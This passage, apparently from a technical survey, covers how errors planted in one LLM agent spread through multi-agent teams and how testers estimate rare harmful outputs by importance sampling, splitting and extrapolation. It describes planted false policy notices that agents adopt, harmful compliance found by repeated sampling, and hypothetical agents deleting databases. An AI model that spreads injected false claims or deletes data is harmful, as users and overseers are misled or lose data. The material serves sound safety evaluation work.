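$$q = (0.7 + 0.3q)^5$$

because each reader must either reject the error or start a smaller outbreak that dies out itself. The solution is about 32%.

Now suppose a check halves the adoption probability to 0.15. Each carrier produces only 0.75 new carriers on average, so every outbreak eventually dies out. The average number of carriers in an outbreak, including the first, is

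$$1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.75} = 4$$

Outbreaks average 4 carriers, but their sizes vary widely. About 44% never spread past the first agent, and the standard deviation is more than 6 carriers. Halving adoption again would reduce the average to 1.6 carriers.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, measured how an error spreads among six copies of Grok 4.3. They planted an error in one copy and tested 36 invented problems, each with two possible answers. A third of the agents that received the error adopted it. The first agent with the error therefore led an average of 0.667 others to adopt it when it had two neighbors, 1.333 with four and 1.667 with five.

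The researchers let the exchange continue on 12 of the problems. On average, 20% of the other five agents eventually adopted the error with two neighbors, and 33% did with four or five. Even when each agent carrying the error passed it to an average of 1.667 others, it did not take over the group, because a group of six soon runs out of agents that have not seen it.

The adoption rate was 0.333 in all three networks. If each copy had decided independently, the rates would probably have differed by a few percentage points. The copies may all have adopted the error on the same 12 problems and rejected it on the other 24, though the averages alone can't confirm this. In that case, the error would usually have spread to every copy or to none, so the average would not describe what happened on a typical problem.

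Niu and colleagues also simulated networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak as large if at least seven agents adopted the error. When each agent with the error passed it to an average of 0.64 others, 5% of outbreaks were large, compared with 20% when the average was 1.2. Large outbreaks were more common above the threshold of 1 but still far from certain.

Adding readers doesn't always help an error spread. If a message influences each reader less as the number of readers grows, the weaker influence can offset the extra readers. Niu and colleagues prove that the two effects cancel exactly when each sender has a fixed total influence that it divides among its readers.

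### The propagation model in *From Spark to Fire*

Xie and colleagues allow for agents that receive the same error from several sources and agents that later drop it:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The product runs over the agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. Here $\beta$ is the probability that a message from a carrier makes its reader adopt the error, and $\delta$ is the probability that an agent drops the error in a given round. The expression in square brackets is the probability that agent $i$ adopts the error from at least one message. With $\beta = 0.3$, an agent that reads messages from two carriers adopts the error with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

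While few agents carry the error, it grows if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\rho(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which others. If every agent reads $k$ others, $\rho(A)$ equals $k$. Each carrier then produces about $\beta k$ new carriers per round for an average of $1/\delta$ rounds, so the condition again says that a carrier must produce more than one new carrier.

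This condition fails for a one-way chain. There, $\rho(A)$ is zero, so the condition predicts that an error will not grow, but coverage reached about 92% in the researchers' chain test. An error can pass through every agent in a chain once without circulating.

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each network. The fitted curves matched the data well, and the fitted value of $\delta$ was at most 0.025. But the agents were passing on a random codeword, which they had no reason to reject. The close fit shows that the equation can describe copying, but it provides little evidence about how agents respond to a claim they could check.

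### How the error is presented

In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. They tested six common multi-agent frameworks, using teams of three or four agents, and some teams included a reviewer. By the end, all the agents had adopted the error in five of the frameworks, and 89% had in the sixth, LangChain.

How far an error spread also depended on which agent had it first. In CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole team. When the researchers planted it in a worker instead, average adoption was only 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph.

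These high rates depend on how the error entered the system. Models learn to follow their instructions, so an agent has good reason to accept a notice that appears in them. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, the final output was usually unaffected, although MetaGPT reproduced the error in 47% of runs on one set of problems. When they added phrases such as "per company policy", the error reached the final output in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

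An error that arises from sampling falls somewhere between these conditions. It lacks the false claim of authority, but it comes from the agent whose job is to supply that fact. Neither the near-zero rates nor the near-total ones reliably indicate how far it would spread.

The study also argues that errors become harder to reverse with time. It cites a rise in contaminated rounds from 1.0 to 3.9 when the researchers intervened at step 6 instead of step 2. But this measure counts rounds before the intervention, so it would rise with delay even if a late correction worked just as well.

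### Chains, hubs and separate agents

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared sparse and dense networks of six GPT-3.5 agents. They forced one agent to give a wrong answer to questions the group had originally answered correctly. The error's effect on the group's answer, adjusted for how many connections each agent had, was up to 19% lower in a chain than in a fully connected network.

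Chains are also worse at spreading correct information. When the researchers gave one agent the right answer to a question the group had missed, a fully connected network used it more often than a chain did. Accuracy was highest in networks with an intermediate density of connections. These results come from GPT-3.5, an old model, so the best density could be quite different for current models.

In a much larger comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) let errors arise naturally. They tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including web research, software repair and financial analysis. They used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave the teams and the single agents equal computing budgets. The relative failure rates in the table are calculated from the average success rates.

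| Arrangement | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent | "Error amplification" in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined at the end | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that discuss with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and some peer discussion | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

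Single agents already failed 53% of the tasks, so the 17.2 cannot mean that teams failed 17 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states more generally that dividing a task among $n$ independent agents with equal error rates makes failure at most $n$ times as likely as for one agent. Kim and colleagues put the task-level failure ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above what their average success rates imply.

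The larger number is meant to measure the extra computation that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in each run's record. It can't measure errors spreading among the independent agents, because those agents exchange no messages. In a regression that included the other coordination measures, amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance (p = 0.658).

Independent agents may have done worse simply because each had a smaller share of the budget and nobody compared their results. For teams that did communicate, the outcome depended heavily on the task. A central coordinator raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, but lowered it on a Minecraft planning task from 56.8% to 28.2%. The financial work could be split into separate lines of research, whereas each planning step depended on the one before.

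Communication reduced factual errors overall. Teams whose agents checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. Communication also created new kinds of error, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these new errors was 1.8% in teams with a central coordinator and 12.4% in teams that combined a coordinator with peer discussion.

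### Errors that nobody planted

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed natural errors along chains of two or three agents. Each agent received the original question and any earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. The experiment produced 1,250 answers in 500 chains, with questions on ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Software split each answer into claims and used reference facts and another model's judgment to score them from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less factual support.

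By this measure, errors shrank along the chain. The average error score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in three-agent chains. When the researchers traced individual claims from one agent to the next, they classified 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened, 21% as preserved errors and 7% as worse. Agents deleted 11%, which can lower the error score without correcting anything. Factual accuracy, which the study scored separately, fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769.

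The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of passing an answer along, because a different model wrote at each position. GPT-5.3 has the same average as the first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B has the same average as the third agents, so GPT-5.3 seems to have always written first and LLaMA last. Some of the improvement could come from ending with a model that scores better on this measure.

A separate test of all six orders suggests that a model's position matters too. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it wrote first in the main experiment, but 0.326 or 0.338 when it wrote last. The choice of final model also mattered, since the lowest score, 0.263, came from a chain that ended with LLaMA.

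The evidence on natural errors is thus more favorable than the evidence from planted-error experiments. But natural errors are not necessarily caused by sampling, since an agent can make the same error on nearly every draw. Kim and colleagues, Jamshidi and colleagues, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* all studied errors that were not planted, but none isolated those that a different draw would have avoided.

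There is therefore almost no direct evidence on how far an unlucky draw spreads. Researchers could get it by resampling one agent's message, as is done for single runs, and letting the rest of the team continue from each version.

### When another agent corrects the error

Two copies of one model have the same weights and often read the same documents, so they can easily make the same mistake. If a model always fails on the same 10% of questions, two copies are both wrong 10% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

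A second copy of an agent is better at catching errors from unlucky sampling than systematic errors, provided it works from the original evidence and has not yet read the first copy's answer. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) states that averaging $k$ outputs divides the variance of their random error by $k$ if the errors are independent. Once one copy has read the other's answer, their errors are no longer independent.

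An agent may fail to correct an error it receives from another agent even when it has enough evidence to do so. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studies such errors. It also cites Huang and colleagues, who found that models performed worse when they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback.

Errors are easier to catch before other agents build on them. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the output of a research agent, which passed financial data to an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. In their example, the research agent gives Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst then calculates an 8.3% increase, and the writer attributes it to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, which has no source documents, approves the report. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the planted errors in the research agent's text but only 50.9%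 in the final report.

Singh and Pawar then added an automatic check that compared numbers with reference values. When it ran after every handoff and passed corrections on, 16.2% of the errors survived in the final report. When it ran only at the end, 58.4% survived, compared with 60.7% without any check. They conclude that timing matters more than the method of checking. However, the check at the end could only flag errors, because no later agent could fix them, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of checking early from the benefit of being able to correct errors.

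Repeating the same check added little. The three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors, and 23.1% of the errors escaped all three. If the checks had missed errors independently, about 10.6% would have escaped. The actual figure was higher because nearly every error that escaped the check after the research agent also escaped the later ones.

The mitigation in *From Spark to Fire* also works on messages between agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the confirmed ones and sends contradicted claims back to the sender with the conflicting evidence. Depending on the setting, it either labels the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them with another model and a knowledge base.

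Across three frameworks and three ways of presenting the error, the system's fastest setting kept the error out of the final output in 89% of runs, and its strictest setting did so in 94%. Asking each agent to review its own work kept it out in 32%. Each usable, uninfected result took about 21,000 tokens on the fastest setting, 58,000 on the strictest and 13,000 with self-review.

Detecting errors without blocking them barely helped. When Xie and colleagues left the checks on but turned off blocking, 3.1% of results were uninfected, against 2.2% with no defense. The full system relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves, and it would probably do less well on claims that no available source could settle.

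## Estimating the chance of a rare outcome from one prompt

A tester can measure how often an agent's own random draws end in a severe outcome by running the same task many times and counting the failures. The prompt, the tools and the starting state of any database stay fixed. The chance that a fixed prompt produces a specified behavior is called the *elicitation probability*. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies a different quantity, because the input varies at random and the model always picks its most probable token.

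### Counting failures

If each run fails with probability $p$ and the tester does $n$ independent runs, the expected number of failures is $np$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$. The relative error of the estimated failure rate is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}{np} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

for small $p$. An error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the agent fails in one run out of 10,000, that takes a million runs, and if each run lasts ten minutes, a million runs take 19 years of machine time. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, put the number at about 10¹¹ runs.

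Testers often see no failures. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. A thousand clean runs give a limit of 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a million requests. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean runs.

Large benchmarks are less reassuring than their size suggests because they spread their runs over many prompts. The 60,000 coding runs described earlier included only ten attempts at each problem in each setup. If an agent did nothing dangerous in ten attempts at a problem, the 95% upper limit on its chance of doing something dangerous in one attempt at that problem would still be 26%.

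### Harmful answers in 10,000 attempts

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled each prompt often enough to reveal fairly rare behavior. They used 313 requests that a safe model should refuse, such as a request for help with a scam email, and included no tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Five models with safety training answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, and another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

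The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer. For comparison, the first column of figures shows this share for a single answer at temperature 0 (greedy decoding).

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

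Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the greedy test but differ by ten points after repeated sampling. Llama could reach 74.0% even if most of its answers were harmless, because a request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

With so many answers, mistakes by the judge also matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge does better than this. If it made this mistake equally often on every model and request, its error rate could be at most about 1 in 50,000. But the judge may be less reliable on borderline answers, which some models could produce more often than others.

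### Drawing from an altered model

Plain sampling spends nearly all of its runs on cases where nothing happens. *Importance sampling* instead draws from an altered model that produces the event more often, and then corrects for the alteration. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model produces run $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the altered model does. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the run contains the event and 0 otherwise. Then

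$$P(\text{event}) = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

The last sum is an average over runs from the altered model, so the tester draws runs from that model, weights each run that contains the event by $p(x)/q(x)$, counts every other run as zero, and averages the results. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful run that the original can.

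Suppose a support agent can delete the order database in two ways, and the true probability of a deletion is 1 in 10,000. The table gives invented probabilities for the original model and two altered ones, treating each way as a single output.

| Way to delete | Original | Altered model A | Weight with A | Altered model B | Weight with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
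| Database query | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 80 |

In 1,000 runs, model A deletes the database about 500 times. Each deletion has a weight of 0.0002, so the weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct answer, 0.0001. The relative error is about 3%. Plain sampling would need ten million runs to get the same relative error.

Model B also deletes the database in half of its runs, but almost always with the shell command. In 99.9% of studies with 1,000 runs, the database query never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00002, five times too low. The tester would see 500 deletions with identical weights and have no reason to suspect a problem. In nearly all the other studies, the query appears once, and its weight of 80 makes the estimate about 800 times too high. The average over all studies is still correct.

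Yang and colleagues separate the two requirements for a good altered model in a formula for the relative variance of an estimate $\hat\mu$ from $N$ runs, where $\mu$ is the true probability:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu})}{\mu^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the share of altered runs that contain the event, and $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how much the alteration changes the relative frequencies of the different ways the event can happen. Model A keeps the original ratio of one shell command to four database queries, so $\chi^2$ is zero and the bracket equals 1. For model B the bracket is about 640,000. The corresponding value for plain sampling is about 10,000, so model B is 64 times worse than not altering the model.

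### Why long outputs are harder

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the weight of a text with $L$ tokens is also a product:

$$w = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell})}{q(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell})}$$

where $y_\ell$ is the token at position $\ell$ and $y_{<\ell}$ is everything before it. Small differences at each token multiply into a large difference over the whole text.

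A simple model shows how fast this happens. Suppose the logarithms of the token weights are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. Their sum has variance $s^2L$. The average weight over all runs from the altered model must be 1, because $\sum_x q(x)\,p(x)/q(x) = 1$, and it follows that the relative variance of the weights is

$$e^{s^2L} - 1$$

With $s = 0.1$, the two models' probabilities for a drawn token typically differ by about 10%.

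| Difference per token, $s$ | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.03 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 8,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.7 |

A relative variance of 22,000 is more than twice that of plain sampling for an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the weights of harmful runs varied this much, importance sampling at 1,000 tokens would be worse than plain sampling, even with an altered model that produced the event in every run.

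The estimates would also usually be too low. At 1,000 tokens with $s = 0.1$, the average weight is 1, but the median is about 0.007. Half of that average comes from the largest 0.08% of the weights, so a study with a few hundred runs would probably include none of them and give an estimate that is far too low.

Only tokens that the model draws affect the weight. Yang and colleagues point out that a longer prompt adds nothing to the product. Tool results don't either, because the same tools respond to both models and the probability of each response cancels out. An agent that reads a 50,000-token file and writes a 20-token command adds only 20 factors. But agents often write long stretches of reasoning between commands, and each token of that reasoning adds a factor too.

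### Fewer samples for single answers

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the same 313 requests. Their altered model was a version of the original that refused less often. They limited the weights in two ways. First, they drew each token from a mixture of the two models' probabilities. If the original model supplies 10% of the mixture, for instance, no token can have a weight above 10. Second, they had the altered model write only the opening and the original model finish the answer. Tokens drawn from the original model have a weight of exactly 1, so only the opening adds noise.

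They used a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to alter the model, how much to mix and when to switch back, then used the same settings for every request. With 1,000 altered answers per request, most of their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain answers. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, a set of 500 plain answers would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

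Importance sampling gave similar savings for flattery and made-up facts in tests on two models with small sets of harmless but leading questions. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

The comparison with plain sampling is a weak test at the lowest probabilities. Finding one harmful answer in 10,000 samples is consistent with any true rate between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. The comparison also excluded requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. For one such request to Phi-4, importance sampling gave a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible number of plain runs could confirm. The true probability may be that low, but the estimate could also be far too low because the altered model missed the most likely kind of harmful answer, as model B did above. Each estimate applies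 only to the exact wording of the request, and a paraphrase can change it by several orders of magnitude.

These models answered a single question without reasoning first. Angell and colleagues give formulas that extend the method to reasoning models and to conversations with several turns, but they do not test them. In both cases the weight would include every token the model draws, even reasoning that the judge never reads. A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens could therefore make the weights useless unless the two models were almost identical for most of it.

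### Events as rare as one in a billion

Angell and colleagues chose from a limited set of alterations, but Yang and colleagues train the altered model. In their method, Iterative Unalignment, a copy of the original model repeatedly generates texts. Each update to the copy makes the event more likely, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. The penalty becomes stronger when the weights grow too uneven.

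An untrained copy almost never produces the event, so the event can't guide the early updates. The method uses a related score instead. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the score might reward any deletion command. This would waste some runs on deletions that fail for lack of permission, but those runs count as zero. A score that leaves out some harmful runs is a bigger problem, because the trained copy may then rarely produce them. Yang and colleagues offer the deletion case as an illustration and did not test it.

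To check estimates near one in a billion, they needed events whose probability they could find in another way. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of one particular token anywhere in a short text. The model reports a probability for that token at every position, whether or not the decoder draws it, and adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate:

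$$\hat{\mu} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\;\mathbf{1}[v \text{ has not appeared before } \ell]$$

where $v$ is the token. One token had a chance of about 4 in a billion of appearing in a 50-token text. About a million runs of this kind measured that chance with a relative standard error of 0.74%, whereas counting actual appearances would have taken more than four trillion runs. Anyone who can see token probabilities can use this shortcut to find how often a rare token will come up. It doesn't work for an outcome such as lost data, which depends on what the agent does after the token.

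Iterative Unalignment estimated the probabilities only from whether the event occurred, as it would have to for a more complicated event, without using the shortcut. The goal was to get 95% of the estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. For tokens with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in 50-token texts by GPT-2 Small, this took about 1,100 runs of the altered model, compared with 92 million of the original. Including training, the altered model took about 37 minutes of computing time and plain sampling about 25 days, a roughly 950-fold saving. The saving in computing time was roughly 1,750-fold for 10-token texts, and it stayed above 800-fold under stricter accuracy targets.

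The savings were much smaller for events that involved several tokens. When three given words had to appear in any order, the rarest event had a probability of about 4 in a million. The method needed 196 times fewer runs than plain sampling, or 11 times fewer with training included. When the three words had to appear in a fixed order, it needed 1,020 to 2,090 times fewer runs for events of similar rarity. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible orders, because the altered model has to keep all of them likely.

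For common events, training the altered model takes more computing than it saves. For example, one combination of three words appeared in about 1 run out of 150, and estimating its probability with the altered model took about 146 times as much computing as plain sampling.

An agent's accidental deletion probably resembles the harder cases, since it can happen through many commands and at many points in a run. The experiments were also much smaller in scale than agent runs. GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters, and the larger model, Gemma-2, has 2.6 billion and generated only 10 tokens at a time in these tests. The method still greatly reduced the sampling needed on Gemma-2, but it was generally less accurate than on GPT-2 Small.

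### How to score a wrong estimate

The usual measure of error, the average squared relative error, can favor a method that always estimates the probability as zero over one that overestimates it. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has a squared relative error of 81.

Yang and colleagues therefore count the orders of magnitude between the estimate and the truth, and treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that remains finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. In their experiments on small models, one method usually scored best when both kinds of error counted about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate scored best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Penalizing underestimates more seems appropriate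 when the damage would be irreversible, although a method that exaggerates every risk would cause many false alarms.

### Rewriting a text again and again

A different approach avoids the product of token weights. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start with one text, cut it at a random point and let the original model write a new ending. They then keep either the new text or the old one, and repeat the process thousands of times. A score $\phi$ measures how extreme each text is. For texts of fixed length, the rule is to accept the new version with probability

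$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\,b(\phi_{\text{new}}-\phi_{\text{old}})}\right)$$

where $b$ sets how strongly the process favors high scores. With $b = 1$, it always accepts a higher score and accepts a score two points lower 13.5% of the time. The original model writes every new ending, so the token probabilities cancel out of this rule. The correction for favoring high scores also depends only on the scores. Dorman and colleagues ran the process at several values of $b$ and combined the results to estimate how often the original model produces each score.

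The rewriting method was tested on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. Each story continued the same opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens and received two scores, a readability index based on word and sentence length and the probability of the text itself. Plain sampling and the rewriting method each used roughly 400 million tokens per score. Rewriting reached outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than any in 4.2 million plain samples. The estimates for the rarest outcomes were still rough, since doubling the number of rewriting steps changed some of them by almost their full value.

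In one of the stories with the worst readability scores, the model named a character "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" more than 50 times, which the index counted as one very long word. None of the worst-scoring stories was written in difficult prose. The model gave these texts a high probability because repetition, once started, was likely to continue, so a search for improbable texts would have missed them.

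The main weakness of rewriting is that each text closely resembles the previous one, so the process can stay among similar texts and never find the event. Yang and colleagues compared rewriting with their own method on five tokens in 10-token texts, giving rewriting about 1.4 times as much computing.

| True probability | Iterative Unalignment | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
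| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

Yang and colleagues ran the competing method themselves, using one schedule for all five tokens rather than tuning it for each. Rewriting may also be poorly suited to checking for a single token, since a text either contains the token or doesn't. But the standard test for whether the process has run long enough can give no warning in such cases, so someone using the method on a real risk might report a probability of zero with misplaced confidence.

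Rewriting the end of an agent's run would mean restoring the files, databases and other tools to their state at the cut, then running the rest of the task again. If the cut were near the start, this would take almost as much work as a new run.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

*Splitting* methods divide an unlikely event into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose an agent opens the folder with the live database in 1% of runs, begins a clean-up there in 1% of those cases, and deletes the database in 1% of the clean-ups. The probability of a deletion is then

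$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-6}$$

With 10,000 runs per stage, each factor has an error of about 10%, and the product about 17%. Plain sampling would need 33 million runs for the same precision. The 10,000 runs in the second stage have to start from the roughly 100 saved situations in which the agent had opened the folder. If a few of those situations are much more dangerous than the others, the true error will be larger than 17%.

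*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to texts without clear stages. The method generates many texts in parallel and pauses at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to reach the event. It then copies texts in promising groups and drops some of the others, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

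For example, suppose 100 unfinished texts each have a weight of 0.01 and two of them look promising. The method could replace those two with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0004, and reduce the other 98 to 50 texts with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the promising copies reach the event and no other text does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Without the copying, if the two promising texts each had a 10% chance of reaching the event, usually neither would have reached it.

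All tokens come from the original model, so the weights contain no token ratios. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method groups the texts, and poor grouping only makes it less precise. The same texts can also be reused if the definition of the event changes, whereas a model altered for one definition may miss the runs that matter for another.

Splitting depends on early signs of the event. Liu and colleagues sort the texts by the model's internal activity or by a score of the unfinished text, and report better estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks such as toxic stories. If a harmless-looking text turns harmful at the last token, there is nothing to sort by beforehand. Splitting can also fail by making too many copies of a few openings. Yang and colleagues tried a related method that favored high-scoring openings, and it was slightly less efficient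 than plain sampling because such copies crowded out the other openings. Keeping some texts in every group, as Liu and colleagues do, should reduce this problem.

Splitting seems to fit agents better than the other methods, because a run has natural places to pause between steps. The tester would need to copy the state of every tool along with the text, and to have some measure of how close the agent is to causing damage. For a deletion, that measure might be the permissions the agent has gained or the files it has opened.

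### Extrapolating from less safe models

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model, but they don't reweight its answers. They blend the two models' scores for every token:

$$z(\alpha) = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{less safe}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the blended model is the less safe model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the original. The method measures how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common. The logarithm of that rate fell roughly along a straight line, which the method extends to $\alpha = 1$.

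If a blend complies 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.7$, extending the line to $\alpha = 1$ gives a rate of about 1 in 3,200 for the original model. Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the measured rates. If the second rate were 2%, the estimate would be about 1 in 560. Measuring at more values of $\alpha$ reduces this error, but data at lower values can't show whether the line bends before $\alpha$ reaches 1.

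Pernice and Aranguri took requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused in all of 100 attempts and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation separated these requests from the rest as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. This test measures how well the method ranks requests by risk, and the ranking can be correct even if every estimated probability is ten times too low.

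Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test. But the importance sampling drew every answer from the less safe model, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights. The result therefore doesn't show that extrapolation beats importance sampling from a well-chosen altered model.

Extrapolation uses no token weights, so long outputs don't cause the same growth in variance. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that it could work for any pass-or-fail test, including one with many turns, but they tested it only on single answers. The straight line may not hold for an agent, because a small change to the model at every token can change which tools the agent calls and what it reads. The failure rate might jump at some value of $\alpha$, or it might fall as the model becomes less safe, for example because the model gets worse at using its tools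 and so causes less damage.

### From single answers to agent runs

All of these methods estimate the probability of an event in a single response to a fixed prompt. Agent runs are easier in one respect, because software can often check the outcome directly. For example, checking whether the order database still exists is more reliable than asking another model whether an answer was harmful.

Run length is the main obstacle for methods that use an altered model, and the obvious remedy is to alter very few draws. In the extreme case, a tester could force one rare token at a chosen position, let the original model finish the run many times, and multiply the failure rate by the token's original probability. That probability is the weight for every run, regardless of length. If a token that begins a deletion command has a probability of one in a million at that position and 30% of the continuations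 lose data, the token contributes 3 in 10 million to the total risk.

The calculation covers only one token at one position after one opening, so the tester has to know where to look and repeat it for many openings. But the tester could compare the contribution of rare tokens with the overall failure rate to find out whether accidents come mainly from very unlikely draws or from ordinary choices that happen to combine badly, a question the other methods don't answer.

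Outside developers can use only some of these methods. Altered models and blended scores require access to the model's weights or at least its token probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-6 Astra. Splitting can work with the model's ordinary outputs if the tester sorts runs by what the agent has done, and rewriting can work with them if every cut falls between two steps. Both require a test environment that the tester can copy and restore. The tester can't undo real emails or payments, so they would have to simulate the email and payment services, and the estimate would then depend on how closely the simulation matches the real ones.

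## Forecasting rare outcomes across many prompts and users

A company can't estimate from one prompt's elicitation probability how often its model will fail in use. Users send millions of different prompts, each with its own elicitation probability, and the company can test only a small sample of them before release.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given prompt, while model B always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others. Both have the same average failure rate, so if a million users each send one prompt chosen at random, either model will fail once on average and has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

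The models behave very differently when prompts repeat. Suppose 1,000 companies each write one prompt for an automated job and run it 1,000 times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in the million runs | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Number of failures, if there are any | Usually 1 or 2 | Almost always 1,000 |
| Chance that a failed job fails again when rerun | 1 in a million | 100% |

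When the same average risk is concentrated in fewer prompts, fewer users see a failure, but those who do see it repeatedly.

A tester can measure model A's failure rate by running any prompt many times or by using one of the more efficient methods for a single prompt. With model B, those methods would correctly return zero for nearly every prompt. The tester would have to find the bad prompt first, and the company could then block it.

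### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

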